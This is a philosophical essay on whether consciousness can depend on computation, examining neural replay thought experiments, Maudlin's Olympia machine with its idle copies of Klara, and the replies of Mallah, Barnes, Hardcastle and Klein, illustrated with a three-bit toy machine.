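To avoid concluding that the scattered brain is conscious, the other theories would have to add that consciousness requires either the brain's three-dimensional structure or causal interaction between its neurons. Gidon and colleagues ask whether such an addition would be ad hoc. The causal requirement would not be ad hoc for a theory on which experience depends on running a computation, because that theory already requires each state to depend on the one before. For such a theory, the argument goes no further than Step 1. A defender of global workspace theory can reply similarly that if a broadcast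 is a signal that other processes receive and use, the replay contains only the firing that a broadcast once caused.

Gidon and colleagues also compare the brain with other organs. Replaying the activity of a stomach would digest food, and replaying the activity of heart muscle would pump blood, even if no heart cell influenced any other, so they ask why a brain should be different. A replayed heart would still pump, because pumping is an effect of its activity, but it wouldn't speed up when its owner ran upstairs, because that is a response to demand. Similarly, the replayed brain still presses the button but no longer detects green light, since it would press the button in the dark. The comparison with the heart doesn't show whether experience is more like an effect or a response.

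Replaying the neural activity of an animal in agony would be cruel if a driven replay involves experience. If it doesn't, the replay would not hurt the animal, although it would show every sign of pain. Visual implants might offer some evidence. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, adding electrodes to a blind patient's visual cortex should, beyond some point, make vision worse, because the electrodes would control too many of the neurons. Unlike the participant in the thought experiment, this patient could give an informative report, because the electrodes would not control the neurons that produce it.

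SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *How much can we change the causality of the brain* (2022), about a preprint of the paper, discusses a similar thought experiment by Anna Schapiro, in which a person waves in a mirror for 30 seconds. In Schapiro's Twitter poll about it, 70 per cent of respondents thought the person would see the wave again during the replay. The share fell to 28 per cent once the experimenters blocked the synapses, 24 per cent once the neurons were in different laboratories, and 11 per cent once they also fired in the wrong order.

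The biggest drop comes when the experimenters block the synapses, although by then the synapses no longer affect which neurons fire. Some respondents may have imagined the recording mixing with the brain's normal activity instead of replacing it. One commenter on the post argued that this would produce chaos, not a second experience of waving. The clamps in Gidon and colleagues' version prevent such mixing because they override every other influence on the neurons' firing.

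The post's author also draws the line at the blocked synapses, but because of memory. Without working synapses, the person could not recall old memories or form new ones. The author concedes that no test could show whether there had been an experience, since reports, behaviour and brain scans would all come from the recording. But a memory formed while the synapses still worked would also come from the recording, and another commenter compared this to implanting a false memory. Whatever memory implies about experience, it doesn't make the replay a run of the computation, because synapses could change during a replay in which no neuron's firing depended on any other's.

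### A replay that does nothing

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, turned from firing to computation. They simulated a tiny visual system with a light sensor, two input nodes and five cortical neurons, a to e. One node drives a and the other drives b. The cortical neurons also form a ring in which each receives signals from the three before it, so d receives signals from a, b and c. Green light switches on both nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red light switches on only b's node, so only b fires, and blue light switches on only a's node, so only a fires. This "hue-computation" stands in for whatever computation a functionalist thinks is responsible for seeing green, so the argument does not require the five neurons to be conscious.

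They recorded the voltages under green light and replayed them in two ways. A *feedforward replay* overwrites each neuron's voltage regardless of what the neuron is doing. A *feedback replay* compares each neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current only to correct a difference. With no light, the feedback device supplied the current that the input nodes would have delivered. With red light, b was already receiving its normal input, so the device injected no current into b and supplied only a's missing input. In both cases all five neurons fired as if the light were green.

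The special case is a feedback replay of the green recording under green light. The neurons already fire as the recording specifies, so the amplifier injects nothing and each neuron fires because of its normal inputs. The paper calls this "Nothing type II", and uses "Nothing type I" for the case where the amplifier is off. With the amplifier on, however, the network would have responded the same way to red light or darkness, so it can no longer distinguish hues and can only go through one sequence.

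If experience depends on computation, and the amplifier changes the computation, then switching on the amplifier changes or ends the experience. But the amplifier changes neither the activity of the neurons nor what causes it, so it is hard to see how it could change the experience. Gidon and colleagues call the device a "counterfactual eraser" and take the result as a challenge to the idea that consciousness arises from computation, whether in brains or in machines.

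This case is harder for a functionalist than Step 1 because the causal links between the neurons are working, whereas the clamps in Step 1 had broken them. It also differs from ordinary ways of switching a mind off. The philosopher Colin Klein, whom *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* cites, points out that anaesthesia presumably works by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have become active. An anaesthetic therefore changes what happens in the brain as well as what could have happened, while the idle amplifier changes only the latter.

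### Leaving the monitor outside

Mallah had already described nearly the same case, a computer in a "straightjacket". An external monitor compares the computer's states with a script and would correct any departure, but none occurs. Mallah replies by leaving the monitor out of the mapping and treating its corrections as a fixed sequence of inputs, which change nothing in this run. A computation with inputs is strictly different from one without, but if the mapping covers only situations in which the inputs have that fixed sequence, they no longer count as inputs. The part of the system inside the straightjacket still runs the original computation.

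We can try this on the three-bit machine by adding three correction bits, one each for x, y and z. A correction of 1 flips the bit the rule just produced, and a correction of 0 leaves it alone. A silent monitor compares each new state with the recording and sets the corrections so that the state matches it. In the run from 110, it sets them to 000 every time. The forcing controller, taken from the driven replay, never reads the machine's state.

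Suppose someone changes the second state from 111 to 101 just after the monitor has checked it. The rule leads from 101 to 110, but the recording has 011 next, so the monitor flips x and z and the machine goes to 011. In this test the silent monitor and the forcing controller look the same. They come apart if we make the same change while holding each device's signals at the values they had in the actual run:

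| Device | Next state without the change | After the change | After the change, with the device's signals held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 011 | 110 | 110 |
| Silent monitor | 011 | 011 | 110 |
| Forcing controller | 011 | 011 | 011 |

The silent monitor's signals were all 000, so the rule still operates when they are held fixed. The controller's signals were the recorded states, and holding those fixed means the rule has no effect. Under Mallah's reply, the monitored machine therefore counts as a run, but a forced replay does not.

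The reply covers the 2025 case too. As long as the injected current stays at zero, as it did under green light, red light makes only b fire and blue light makes only a fire. The five neurons therefore perform the hue-computation whether the amplifier is on or off. The larger system of neurons and amplifier does not perform it, because it gives the same response to every light. The amplifier changes only what this larger system computes, while the paradox depends on a change in what the five neurons compute.

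*Does neural computation feel like something?* addresses the objection that the amplifier is external. It models the network as a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules, and argues that what matters to a functionalist is whether the amplifier changes the functional organisation, wherever it is located. Showing the network a red light during the replay demonstrates that it does, because the machine can no longer reach states that it would otherwise have reached. The amplifier is therefore part of the machine's rules.

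But this demonstration tests the neurons and the amplifier together, and a functionalist needs a reason to identify the mind with that larger system. An anaesthetist might watch a patient's brain, ready to put her to sleep if she starts to think about her mother. If she thinks about dinner instead, the anaesthetist does nothing. Together they form a system that can't complete a thought about the patient's mother, but this is no reason to say her thoughts about dinner are different or missing.

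Similarly, according to the paper, glasses that turn all light green leave the computation intact because they act only on its input, even though they also prevent the network from responding to red. If we treat the amplifier's current as an input, the idle amplifier disrupts the computation no more than the glasses do. Even the feedback replay under red light then looks less like a playback, because the current into neuron a replaces the signal from its missing node and the other neurons respond to a as usual. The cortical network is running on an artificial input, although the larger computation that starts with the light is not running.

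The paper also compares its device with one that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined in 1969. Jones has decided to commit an immoral act, and someone has secretly put a device in his brain that will make him do it if he changes his mind. He commits the act of his own accord, the device does nothing, and Frankfurt holds him responsible. The paper asks whether a functionalist can agree, given that a counterfactual eraser might have removed Jones's consciousness. If the relevant computation belongs to Jones's neurons, the idle device hasn't removed anything.

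Neurons are noisy, so in living tissue the amplifier would almost always be cancelling the present noise and restoring the recorded noise. Mallah's reply would then have to cover inputs other than zero. In the three-bit machine, a fixed correction of 001 sends 111 to 010 and 101 to 111. The next state still depends on the previous one, but by a different rule. A brain that tolerates some noise might still follow its usual rules if the amplifier's currents are small, but not if they are large. However, the paradox requires a device that does nothing, so larger currents weaken the paradox as well as Mallah's reply.

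Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, a reply to Maudlin, separates the silent case from the forced one by a different test from Mallah's. The test requires the input to be an active cause of the computational activity. Green light meets this condition when the amplifier makes no corrections, but not during a feedforward replay, which would produce the same firing without the light. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) excludes counterfactuals that depend on components idle during the actual run. This seems to rule out the amplifier's unused corrections, although the amplifier is not completely idle, since it measures the voltages throughout.

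Gidon and colleagues suggest that experience may instead depend on "natural counterfactuals", which belong to the brain's physical make-up and which nobody can erase without changing its structure or dynamics. An amplifier that injects no current does not change these. But it also does not change what the neurons would compute if it continued to inject none, so this gives no reason to prefer natural counterfactuals to computational ones. The puzzle also arises outside computational theories. Gidon and colleagues accept that an idle amplifier can reduce consciousness under integrated information theory too, but they see no formal challenge there because that theory concerns what a system is, not what it does. A functionalist who includes a system's capacities in its organisation could give much the same answer.

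Mallah recognises that the freedom to choose a boundary needs limits. In another of his examples, one row of switches holds an input and another holds an output that happens to be correct. Someone called Bob would set the right output if he came by and saw a different input, but he never comes. If his possible visit counted as part of the machine, inert bits would again count as computing anything. Without Bob, nothing connects the two rows, whereas the three-bit machine still has everything it needs to get from one state to the next without the silent monitor.

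## Maudlin's machine with parts that never move

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin had earlier imagined a machine that only plays back a script, with working computers beside it that would take over if anything departed from the script. In the run that matters to his argument, nothing does, so the computers never move. This reverses the arrangement with the silent monitor, which stood beside a working machine and would have forced it back to a script. Maudlin called his machine Olympia, after the mechanical woman in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*, and used it to argue that running a program can't be what gives anyone an experience.

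### The three claims

Maudlin describes computations in terms of Turing machines. A Turing machine's rules form its *machine table*. Like the eight-row table for the three-bit machine, this table covers every combination of internal state and symbol on the tape, including those that don't come up.

According to Maudlin, someone who thinks that experience is a matter of computation has to accept two claims about any experience, such as a toothache. The *sufficiency claim* is that some program, tape and series of steps would produce a toothache in any machine that ran the program on the tape through those steps. The *necessity claim* is that nothing can have a toothache unless it is performing some nontrivial computation. Without the necessity claim, a thing with no interesting computational structure could have a toothache, and computation would not be essential to having one.

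The remaining claim is the activity thesis, which Maudlin finds almost inescapable. Experiences happen at particular times. Someone can have a toothache at 12:05 or wonder about Fermat's last theorem for five minutes, and the natural explanation is that the experience depends on what the brain is doing at the time. Stimulating part of the brain can also produce a pain or a visual experience at that moment. Maudlin's argument uses only a narrow consequence of the thesis, that an inert object placed near a system can't start, stop or change an experience if it never interacts with the system.

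Maudlin then looks for the least active machine that could be conscious. To run a program, a machine has to go through the right states and make the right changes to its tape. It also has to be a machine that would have followed the program if the tape had been different, and each alternative leads to further alternatives. Olympia meets this last requirement with almost no activity, although the requirement seems to call for a great deal.

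Maudlin rules out tricks like Putnam's. A rock on a table doesn't change state just because someone counts "on the table from 12:00 to 12:01" and "on the table from 12:01 to 12:02" as different states. Maudlin requires changes of state to be physical changes, and each place on the tape to be a separate object whose own condition determines its symbol. Klein, in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, points out that the argument therefore doesn't need the claim that any complex object runs every program. Maudlin assumes that the counterfactual condition rules that claim out.

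### Building Olympia

Maudlin starts with a machine called Klara that already runs the program. Klara could be made of anything, but he imagines clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system, with a row of water troughs as its tape. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and writes by filling the trough or opening its drain.

The order of the troughs doesn't matter as long as Klara has a map of them, so Maudlin lines up the ones that Klara visits in this run in the order of the visits. If Klara visits a place twice, he puts a trough at both points in the line and joins the two with a pipe, so that filling or emptying one does the same to the other. Scurfield (2005), in *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, gives the example of a run that visits places 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3. This run needs six troughs, with one pipe joining the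 two for place 1 and another joining the two for place 2. Klara may still do long calculations to find the next trough, but it is always the one to the right.

Maudlin replaces Klara with a much simpler device, an armature (a moving arm) that carries a hose along the line of troughs. The hose fills the troughs that Klara filled, and the arm hits a rod to open the drain of each trough that Klara emptied. Barriers keep water out of the other troughs. The arm makes the same changes as Klara in the same order, and its positions above the troughs can stand for the states that Klara went through.

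However, the arm never checks what is in a trough. Someone who knew how the run would go put the rods and barriers in place beforehand, so the arm plays back a recording. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, objects that the arm does respond to something, because it knocks out a stopper only where one sticks out. But the stoppers that stick out are part of the recording, and the arm would hit the same ones whatever the troughs contained.

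Maudlin thinks that if the arm computes anything, it computes a constant function, which gives the same output for every input. This is as trivial as a computation can be, so by the necessity claim the arm alone has no toothache. Standish says the argument assumes, without stating it, that such a device is too simple to be conscious, but Maudlin states this assumption as the necessity claim.

To supply what the arm lacks, Maudlin fits a float to each trough. A latch holds the float at the height of the water in the original run and opens as the arm arrives. The float stays where it is if the water is at that height, but otherwise it rises or falls and pulls a chain connected to a complete copy of Klara. The copy has its reading head in that trough, and a block of wood between its gears holds it in the state Klara was in at that step. The chain pulls out the block, the copy starts working,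 and another chain stops the arm. Every trough in the line has its own copy of Klara, and one more stands at the end to carry on after the arm has finished.

Olympia is all of these parts together. By Maudlin's definition, Olympia is in a given state if a running copy of Klara is in that state, or if the arm is passing a trough at which Klara was in that state. With the expected tape, the arm takes Olympia through the right states and makes the right changes. With a different tape, the arm still does this until it reaches the first trough that differs. A copy of Klara that is already in the right state then takes over and follows the program from there. Olympia therefore satisfies the machine table whatever the tape contains. For Maudlin, being programmed is "nothing over and above having just these dispositions", so Olympia is running the program even when only the arm moves.

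### An Olympia for three bits

A version for the three-bit machine has four stations in a row, each with one trough for x, one for y and one for z. Pipes connect the troughs for the same bit across stations, so there are still only three bits. The run starts with 110 in the troughs and the arm at station 1. The arm sets the troughs to 111 at station 1, 011 at station 2, and 000 at stations 3 and 4. It never checks how much water is already in them.

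A working copy of the three-bit machine stands beside each station, with pipes to the troughs and a block in its gears. Latches hold the floats at the heights for 110 at station 1, 111 at station 2, 011 at station 3 and 000 at station 4. Suppose someone drains y, changing 111 to 101, just before the arm reaches station 2. The float for y drops, the copy starts and the arm stops. The copy applies the rule to 101 and sets the troughs to 110.

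The device has four stations and its troughs have eight possible states, so it could be in 32 situations, and it follows the rule in all of them. The arm handles four, and the copies would handle the other 28, none of which occurs in the run from 110. Unlike the technician's panel, which failed the intervention test, this device passes it for every possible change. Yet if nobody changes anything, the arm does just what the panel did.

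### The contradiction

Suppose Klara's program produces a toothache. By the sufficiency claim, Olympia has a toothache while running it. During that time the arm moves, water flows and latches open, but the copies of Klara stay still. Nothing travels along the chains, which hang so slack that their links may not even touch. By the activity thesis, the toothache depends only on what is happening, so the arm would produce the same toothache if someone took the copies away. But the arm alone performs no nontrivial computation, so by the necessity claim it would not produce a toothache.

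Maudlin concludes that a computational theory of consciousness is impossible. He thinks its defenders can't give up the sufficiency claim, and that giving up the necessity claim would leave little of the idea that minds arise from complex computation. They could try to keep the activity thesis by saying that the activity is different when the copies are there, because different things would have happened if the tape had been different. Maudlin replies that this would leave the thesis without content. A dualist, who thinks the mind is a separate substance, could then accept it too, by counting every difference in the soul as a difference in physical activity.

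Maudlin's argument avoids a weakness in Marchal's, where the film kept the beams of light the same but changed what caused them. In Olympia the causes stay the same too, because the arm fills and empties the troughs in the same way whether or not the copies are there.

### Pins, blocks and rust

Maudlin supports his view of activity with an example from Kevin Kelly. On a deterministic pinball table, a ball that starts from the same place with the same speed always takes the same path. Removing a few pins that the ball never comes near changes what would happen in other circumstances, because a harder push might now send the ball somewhere new. But on its usual path the ball still hits the same pins in the same way, and a physicist would explain its motion exactly as before.

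Removing all the copies of Klara is a much bigger change than removing a few pins, so someone might suspect that it affects the arm. Maudlin therefore describes two very small changes that have the same result.

One change is to hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, without touching them. If a chain ever pulled out the wooden block, the gears would jam against the metal. The copies can therefore no longer take over, so Olympia is no longer running the program. The computationalist has to say that the toothache has gone, although the metal has never touched anything.

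The other is a subtraction. Olympia runs again and again on the same tape while the chains slowly rust. At some point they become so weak that a pull would break them instead of removing the blocks. The run just before this point comes with a toothache and the run just after it doesn't, but the machine operates the same way in both because nothing ever pulls on the chains.

With the three-bit version, the intervention test detects all these changes, but watching an ordinary run detects none of them:

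| Device | State after 111 | State after someone changes 111 to 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm alone | 011 | 011 |
| Arm with working copies | 011 | 110 |
| Metal between the copies' gears | 011 | Not 110, because the copy jams |
| Chains rusted through | 011 | 011, because the chain breaks and the arm carries on |

Maudlin imagines a single critical point, but real chains would fail one by one. If only the chains at station 2 have rusted through, the three-bit device still follows the rule in 25 of the 32 situations. We can't tell from the three claims whether such a device has a full toothache, part of one or none. Gradual failure makes the sudden loss less certain, but it doesn't explain how the condition of an unused chain could affect a toothache at all.

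Maudlin thinks that even if a computationalist gave up the activity thesis and said that experience depends on more than activity, it would still be a mystery how a piece of metal that touches nothing could end a toothache. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* similarly says, citing Fekete and Edelman, that anyone who thinks experience depends on what a system could have done must explain how.

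Maudlin also applies the point to brains. Suppose two perfect recordings of a person's brain show every neuron firing in the same pattern, but between the recordings someone cut a synapse that played no part in either. A researcher would infer that the person had the same experience both times, but a computationalist has to allow that the person may have been conscious only the first time. This example is less troubling than the metal plates, because one synapse affects only a little of what a brain would do in other circumstances, while the plates disable every copy of Klara at once.

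### Strange materials

Many arguments against computational theories describe a computer made of something absurd, such as windmills and old beer cans, and rely on the reader's feeling that such things can't be conscious. Maudlin calls this the "ploy of funny instantiation" and rejects it. He can't understand how pulses of water in pipes could produce a toothache, but he finds it no easier to understand how impulses in neurons can.

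Maudlin also rejects John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols, and concludes that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Maudlin imagines a similar room where the man carries out a program for a toothache. Nobody would expect the man's own tooth to hurt, and if the program did produce a toothache, it would belong to a separate mind. Maudlin isn't persuaded by objections about slowness either. He agrees it would be odd for a machine to have an experience if it took one step every thousand years and spent the other 999 in pieces, but he sees no way to turn that oddness into an objection.

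Olympia is made of strange materials too, but the argument compares Olympia with and without its idle parts, and the arm and troughs are the same in both cases. The argument would also be the same if the copies of Klara were silicon chips or living tissue.

Maudlin largely accepts that materials don't matter. Computationalists often imagine replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts that do the same job. He allows that the resulting brain might be conscious, and so might a brain made of tanks and pipes, because in each of them one part still acts on the next. A computational description doesn't require even this, since information can pass between two things without any physical process connecting them. A slack chain in working order carries information about the water level to the copy of Klara, because a different level would have pulled out the block. A rusted chain carries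 no such information, even though it is equally slack.

The silicon example is also a problem for computationalists who dismiss Maudlin's intuitions. People find it persuasive because they can't see how it could matter whether neurons or chips carry the signals. But someone who thinks a piece of metal touching nothing can end a toothache has little reason to be confident that a toothache would survive replacing every neuron with a chip.

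### Intelligence and understanding

A computationalist might give up a computational theory of experience but keep one of intelligence or understanding. Intelligence is more like a capacity than an experience such as a toothache is, so it more plausibly depends on what someone would do in other circumstances.

Maudlin thinks this retreat fails, because capacities show themselves in particular acts. Suppose Olympia's arm goes through the steps by which a program solves a certain problem, and that program is meant to make a machine intelligent. With the metal plates out of the way, Olympia solves the problem intelligently. If someone moves the plates a few centimetres so that they would jam the gears, Olympia solves it stupidly, although the arm does exactly the same thing. If the output is a sentence, Olympia means it only when the plates are out of the way.

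We do judge understanding partly by what people would do. A student who has memorised a proof may recite it perfectly without understanding it, and we find this out by asking about a different case. But reciting a proof and working it out are different processes, whereas Olympia goes through the same process with the plates in either position. Maudlin thinks a functionalist should therefore agree with him, because functionalists look beyond behaviour to what causes it, and neither the plates nor the copies help to cause anything that Olympia does.

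Maudlin's argument doesn't rule out theories that base experience on active causal links. Running a certain kind of program may even be necessary for experience or intelligence, as long as the physical activity itself supports the program's counterfactuals. In Klara, the gears that produce one state would have produced a different one if the tape had been different. In Olympia, the arm carries out the activity, while the copies of Klara support the counterfactuals. Maudlin compares the copies to the still frames of a film, each holding a moment of Klara's operation, and the arm to the projector that briefly animates each in turn. He doesn't say exactly which causal links experience requires, only that describing a system as running a program isn't enough to identify them.

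### Whether Olympia runs the program

Maudlin never denies that Olympia runs the program, and his argument depends on its doing so. If the question is only about computation, there is no contradiction. A toothache seems to depend on what is happening at the time, but the counterfactual condition already implies that running a program doesn't. As Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, puts the contrast before arguing that computationalists can escape the problem, "Consciousness supervenes on activity; computation supervenes on structure." (To supervene on something is to depend on it in such a way that one can't change unless the other does.)

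Hardcastle describes a similar machine for multiplication. The water level in each tank stands for a number, and one of the two numbers always happens to be zero, so the arm only has to empty tanks. To make the machine a multiplier, someone must add tanks and floats that would handle other numbers, and these never move. Reasoning like Maudlin's would then show that there can be no computational theory of multiplication, which Hardcastle takes as a sign that Maudlin's argument has gone wrong. But that conclusion about multiplication follows only if a machine's activity alone determines whether it is multiplying, and there is much less reason to believe this about multiplication than about pain.

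This makes instances harder to count. In a warehouse full of Olympias with their arms moving in step, only those with sound chains would be running the program, and nobody could tell them from the ones with rusted chains by watching. Someone would have to inspect the chains or change the water levels.

In the earlier examples, the machines that would have responded correctly to a different state were also the ones that produced each state by applying the rule. Olympia separates these two properties. In a re-execution of the three-bit machine, 111 produces 011, and 101 would have produced 110. At station 2 of the three-bit Olympia, 101 would also have led to 110, but the arm turns 111 into 011, and it would make the same movements if the copies weren't there. If a run of the three-bit machine only requires that the right states would have followed, this is one. If the parts that apply the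 rule must produce each state from the one before, this is still a playback, even though working machines are available to take over.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* leans towards the stricter requirement, although it mistakes the armature, which moves, for Olympia's idle part. *Olympia and Other O-Machines* accepts that Olympia computes, but classes it as one of Turing's O-machines, which can get answers from an outside source, rather than an ordinary Turing machine.

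## Whether unused capacities can matter: replies to Maudlin

Maudlin's contradiction depends on the sufficiency claim, the necessity claim, the activity thesis and the claim that his machine, Olympia, runs the program while most of its parts stay still. Anyone who wants to keep a computational theory of experience has to reject at least one of these. Nearly all the replies reject either the activity thesis or the claim that Olympia runs the program.

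### Letting capacities count

A computationalist can reject the activity thesis and say that experience depends on what a system could do as well as on what it does. Many ordinary facts are like this. A watchman sitting in a quiet bank at night is guarding it, but a man in the same chair who has agreed to let burglars in is not. If no burglars come, the two men may behave identically all night. Under the counterfactual condition, whether a system runs a program also depends on what it could do. If having an experience is a matter of running a program, then whether a system has an experience must depend on this too.

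Maudlin thinks pain is different from guarding because a pain exists only in being felt, and feeling it is a single event that is complete when it happens. So he expects whatever produces the pain to be causally connected at the time, which leaves no role for an object cut off from everything else.

Mallah treats the question of whether idle parts matter as a clash of intuitions. Nobody can check whether anything other than their own brain is conscious, so no experiment on Olympia would settle it. Mallah counters the intuition that idle parts are irrelevant with the intuition that if-then relationships and feedback loops are the sort of thing consciousness would depend on. Such relationships can depend on parts that do nothing in a particular run.

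Mallah adds that idle parts still obey the laws of physics. The net force on an object equals its mass times its acceleration even when the forces on it cancel out. The block of wood in a copy of Klara stays still because the forces on it cancel, and it would move if they didn't. Mallah concludes that idle parts have if-then properties throughout the run.

But a rusted chain obeys the same law, and it has an if-then property too, since it would break if someone pulled it. So the law doesn't distinguish a working chain from a rusted one. They differ in how much force each link can bear, which depends on how much sound metal it has left. This real physical difference is present during the toothache. Maudlin can accept all this, because his complaint is that the difference has no effect on the arm. He also sets aside the motion of particles inside the chain, since his argument would work equally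 well in a world of solid, inert matter.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* has a better example of inactivity that matters. In an AI model, a zero in a list of numbers carries information, and so does an artificial neuron that doesn't fire. Similarly, when the three-bit machine is in state 110, the XOR gate outputs 1 partly because z is 0.

Olympia's copies have a small role of this kind. If a copy started, its return chain would stop the arm, so when the chains work, the arm continues past station 2 partly because the copy there stays still. If the chains were rusted, the arm would continue regardless of what the copy did. Anyone who counts absences as causes can therefore say that a working chain contributes something to the actual run. But the chain only allows the arm to continue, while the rods and barriers determine which troughs the arm fills and empties, and would do so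 in the same way without the chain.

### Copies that run in other branches

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the universe. Standish has suggested that this would remove the conflict between computation and activity. In some branches, a trough contains the wrong amount of water, a chain pulls out a block and a copy of Klara runs. If we count the activity in all the branches, an unjammed Olympia and a jammed one do different things, so a computationalist could keep the activity thesis.

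This keeps the wording of the thesis but removes much of the reason for believing it. Maudlin argued that a thing can't affect an experience if it never interacts with the system having that experience. A copy running in another branch doesn't interact with the arm in this one.

The difference between the two machines also becomes a matter of proportion, because the metal plates will have fallen out in some branches of the jammed Olympia, and the chains will have snapped in some branches of the unjammed one. And if physicists found that there is only one branch, this reply would no longer answer Maudlin. Mallah considers how computers could exist within the branches of a quantum universe, but holds that the definition of implementation is mathematical and mustn't depend on what physicists discover.

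### Experiences without the program

Hardcastle argues that Maudlin's claims are compatible once we distinguish a particular calculation from the program it belongs to. The calculation depends only on what happens at the time, while running the program also depends on calculations the machine never carries out. In Hardcastle's water-tank multiplier, multiplying 0 by 7 needs only the arm that empties a tank, but running a multiplication program also needs the idle tanks and floats. Similarly, a particular toothache needs only the right physical changes, but being a conscious system requires a program.

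On this view, the metal plates can't end a toothache, but the arm has the toothache even when it is alone. Hardcastle has therefore in effect given up the necessity claim. Hardcastle accepts that the arm has experiences without being a conscious system, and says the same of leaves in a yard. If the wind briefly blew them into a pattern that matched Hardcastle's brain state on waking, they would have the same experience for that moment.

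The distinction is hard to maintain even for multiplication. A machine would empty a tank to multiply 0 by 7, but also to find the smaller of 0 and 7, so the emptying alone doesn't determine which calculation the machine is doing. Hardcastle recognises this and appeals to the idle tanks to settle it, but then the act of multiplying depends on the idle tanks too. The activity alone guarantees only that the output is the one multiplication would have given. If that is enough for an experience, then a playback can have one, and so can a film whose scratches match the right pattern by luck. In that case, it is hard to see what computation would still contribute to the theory.

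### Whether the tape drives the arm

Others reply that Olympia doesn't run the program, even though it satisfies the whole machine table. In *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, Barnes argues that the input must also be an active cause of the computational activity, and that Olympia fails this condition. The water level drives Klara's gears, but it doesn't help to determine what Olympia's arm does to a trough. The right water level does allow the arm to carry on, but Barnes doesn't count this as being an active cause.

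Maudlin defines being programmed entirely in terms of dispositions, so Barnes needs a reason to require more, and one of Maudlin's own examples suggests one. He contrasts computational states with a valve lifter, an engine part that must supply enough force to lift a valve. A spare valve lifter mounted beside the working one isn't lifting anything, even if it would immediately take over if the other failed. Maudlin thinks a computational description doesn't specify a physical job of this sort. But if running a program is something a machine does, it seems reasonable to require that the parts able to apply the rule be the ones applying it.

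The condition needs to be more specific, however, because a small change to Olympia would satisfy it. Suppose the arm locks at each station until the water there is at the right levels. At station 2, the levels for 111 release the arm, which then sets the troughs to 011. The water is now an active cause of what the arm does, but the copies are still idle and the arm still follows a prepared sequence.

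Barnes could answer that the input must produce the result in the way the rule describes. In the three-bit machine, the new z depends on x and y but not on the old z. If someone drains only z at station 2, turning 111 into 110, the locked arm stops. So the part that would have set the new z responds to a bit it should ignore.

### Answers prepared in advance

Colin Klein reaches a similar verdict by asking what kind of machine Olympia is. In *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), he classes any machine that merely reproduces a prepared series of changes with Turing's O-machines, even if it would behave like a Turing machine in other circumstances. In the usual examples of O-machines, an outside source answers questions that no ordinary Turing machine could. Klara could compute all of Olympia's answers, but they are built into the rods and barriers before the run begins.

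Klein bases the classification on the idea that a machine's basic operations are the places where someone can intervene in how it computes. The intervention test in earlier examples changed a state, and Olympia passed it. A test that changes the rule gives a different result. Suppose a technician alters the AND gate in the working three-bit machine so that it always gives 0. If the machine starts at 110, the new x and y are both 1 as before, but the new z is 0. The machine therefore stays at 110 forever, and one alteration has changed every step.

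If the technician alters the AND gate in every copy in the three-bit Olympia, the arm still takes the troughs through 111, 011 and 000. If the technician instead changes the arm's instructions so that it leaves z empty at station 1, the troughs are at 110 when the arm reaches station 2. The float for z then drops and a copy takes over, following the original rule. This changes one recorded result without changing what AND does anywhere else. No part of the arm corresponds to the AND gate.

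In a handbook chapter on Maudlin's paper, Klein points out that Maudlin reads computationalism narrowly, as the claim that some Turing machine can be conscious. Someone who makes that claim doesn't have to say anything about a machine with a different architecture, such as Olympia. Klein therefore denies that Olympia threatens arguments about Turing machines.

Maudlin could object that his sufficiency claim covers every machine that satisfies the machine table, whatever its architecture. Klein's reply therefore works only if the table leaves out something important, and computationalists must then decide how much else about architecture matters. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* notes that translating a program for another kind of machine can add, remove and reorder steps. An ordinary version of Microsoft Word couldn't run on a machine based on the lambda calculus, a formal system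 built from functions, because such a machine has no loops or stored variables. If architecture matters to minds, moving a mind's program to a different kind of computer might change the mind or end it.

Olympia may also fail for a reason unrelated to its idle parts. Maudlin lets the arm's position stand for Klara's state. But the arm reaches a given trough only if all the earlier ones held the expected symbols, so its position also reveals what those symbols were. The arm works like the clock in Chalmers's clock and dial. Mallah's rule against states that reveal too much about their past therefore seems to exclude Maudlin's mapping, although Mallah doesn't use it against Olympia. The rule doesn't exclude the three-bit version, because its bits are in the troughs and don't have to be read from the arm's position.

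### Dispositions in use

In an earlier paper (2008), Klein calls Maudlin's difficulty the Superfluous Structure Problem and proposes to solve it by defining implementation in terms of dispositions. A disposition is a tendency that a thing has because of its own makeup, as a wine glass is fragile because of the glass it is made of. We usually discover dispositions by asking what a thing would do in a given situation, but the answers can mislead. A fragile glass packed in foam wouldn't break if dropped. A steel ball fixed to a bomb that explodes on impact would break if dropped, even though steel balls aren't fragile.

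Olympia is like the ball with the bomb. It would have produced the right result if the water had been different, but only because of the copies standing next to the arm. The computer with a silent monitor is like the glass in foam, because its gates still have the capacity to follow its rule even though the monitor would have stopped them.

Klein holds that computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries it out. When the three-bit machine is at 111, the AND gate receives 1 and 1 and outputs 1, while the XOR gate receives the same inputs and outputs 0. The run exercises the gates' dispositions to respond in these ways. Olympia's arm exercises different dispositions. It moves to the right and knocks any rod in its path while its hose fills any trough without a barrier, but none of this is a response to the values of the bits. So we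 can tell from what the arm does that it isn't performing the computation, without inspecting the chains. Adding copies of Klara, jamming them or letting their chains rust doesn't change this.

The account also lets an incomplete machine run a program. In the run from 110, the XOR gate never receives a y of 0 with a z of 1. Suppose the gate has a fault that would make it give the wrong answer only for that input. The machine would go wrong when started from 001 or 101, so it fails the counterfactual condition. But Klein holds that a system can implement a program running on some inputs and not others, and the run from 110 doesn't involve the fault. Similarly, cutting a synapse that played no part in a person's brain activity wouldn't take away the experience that accompanied that activity.

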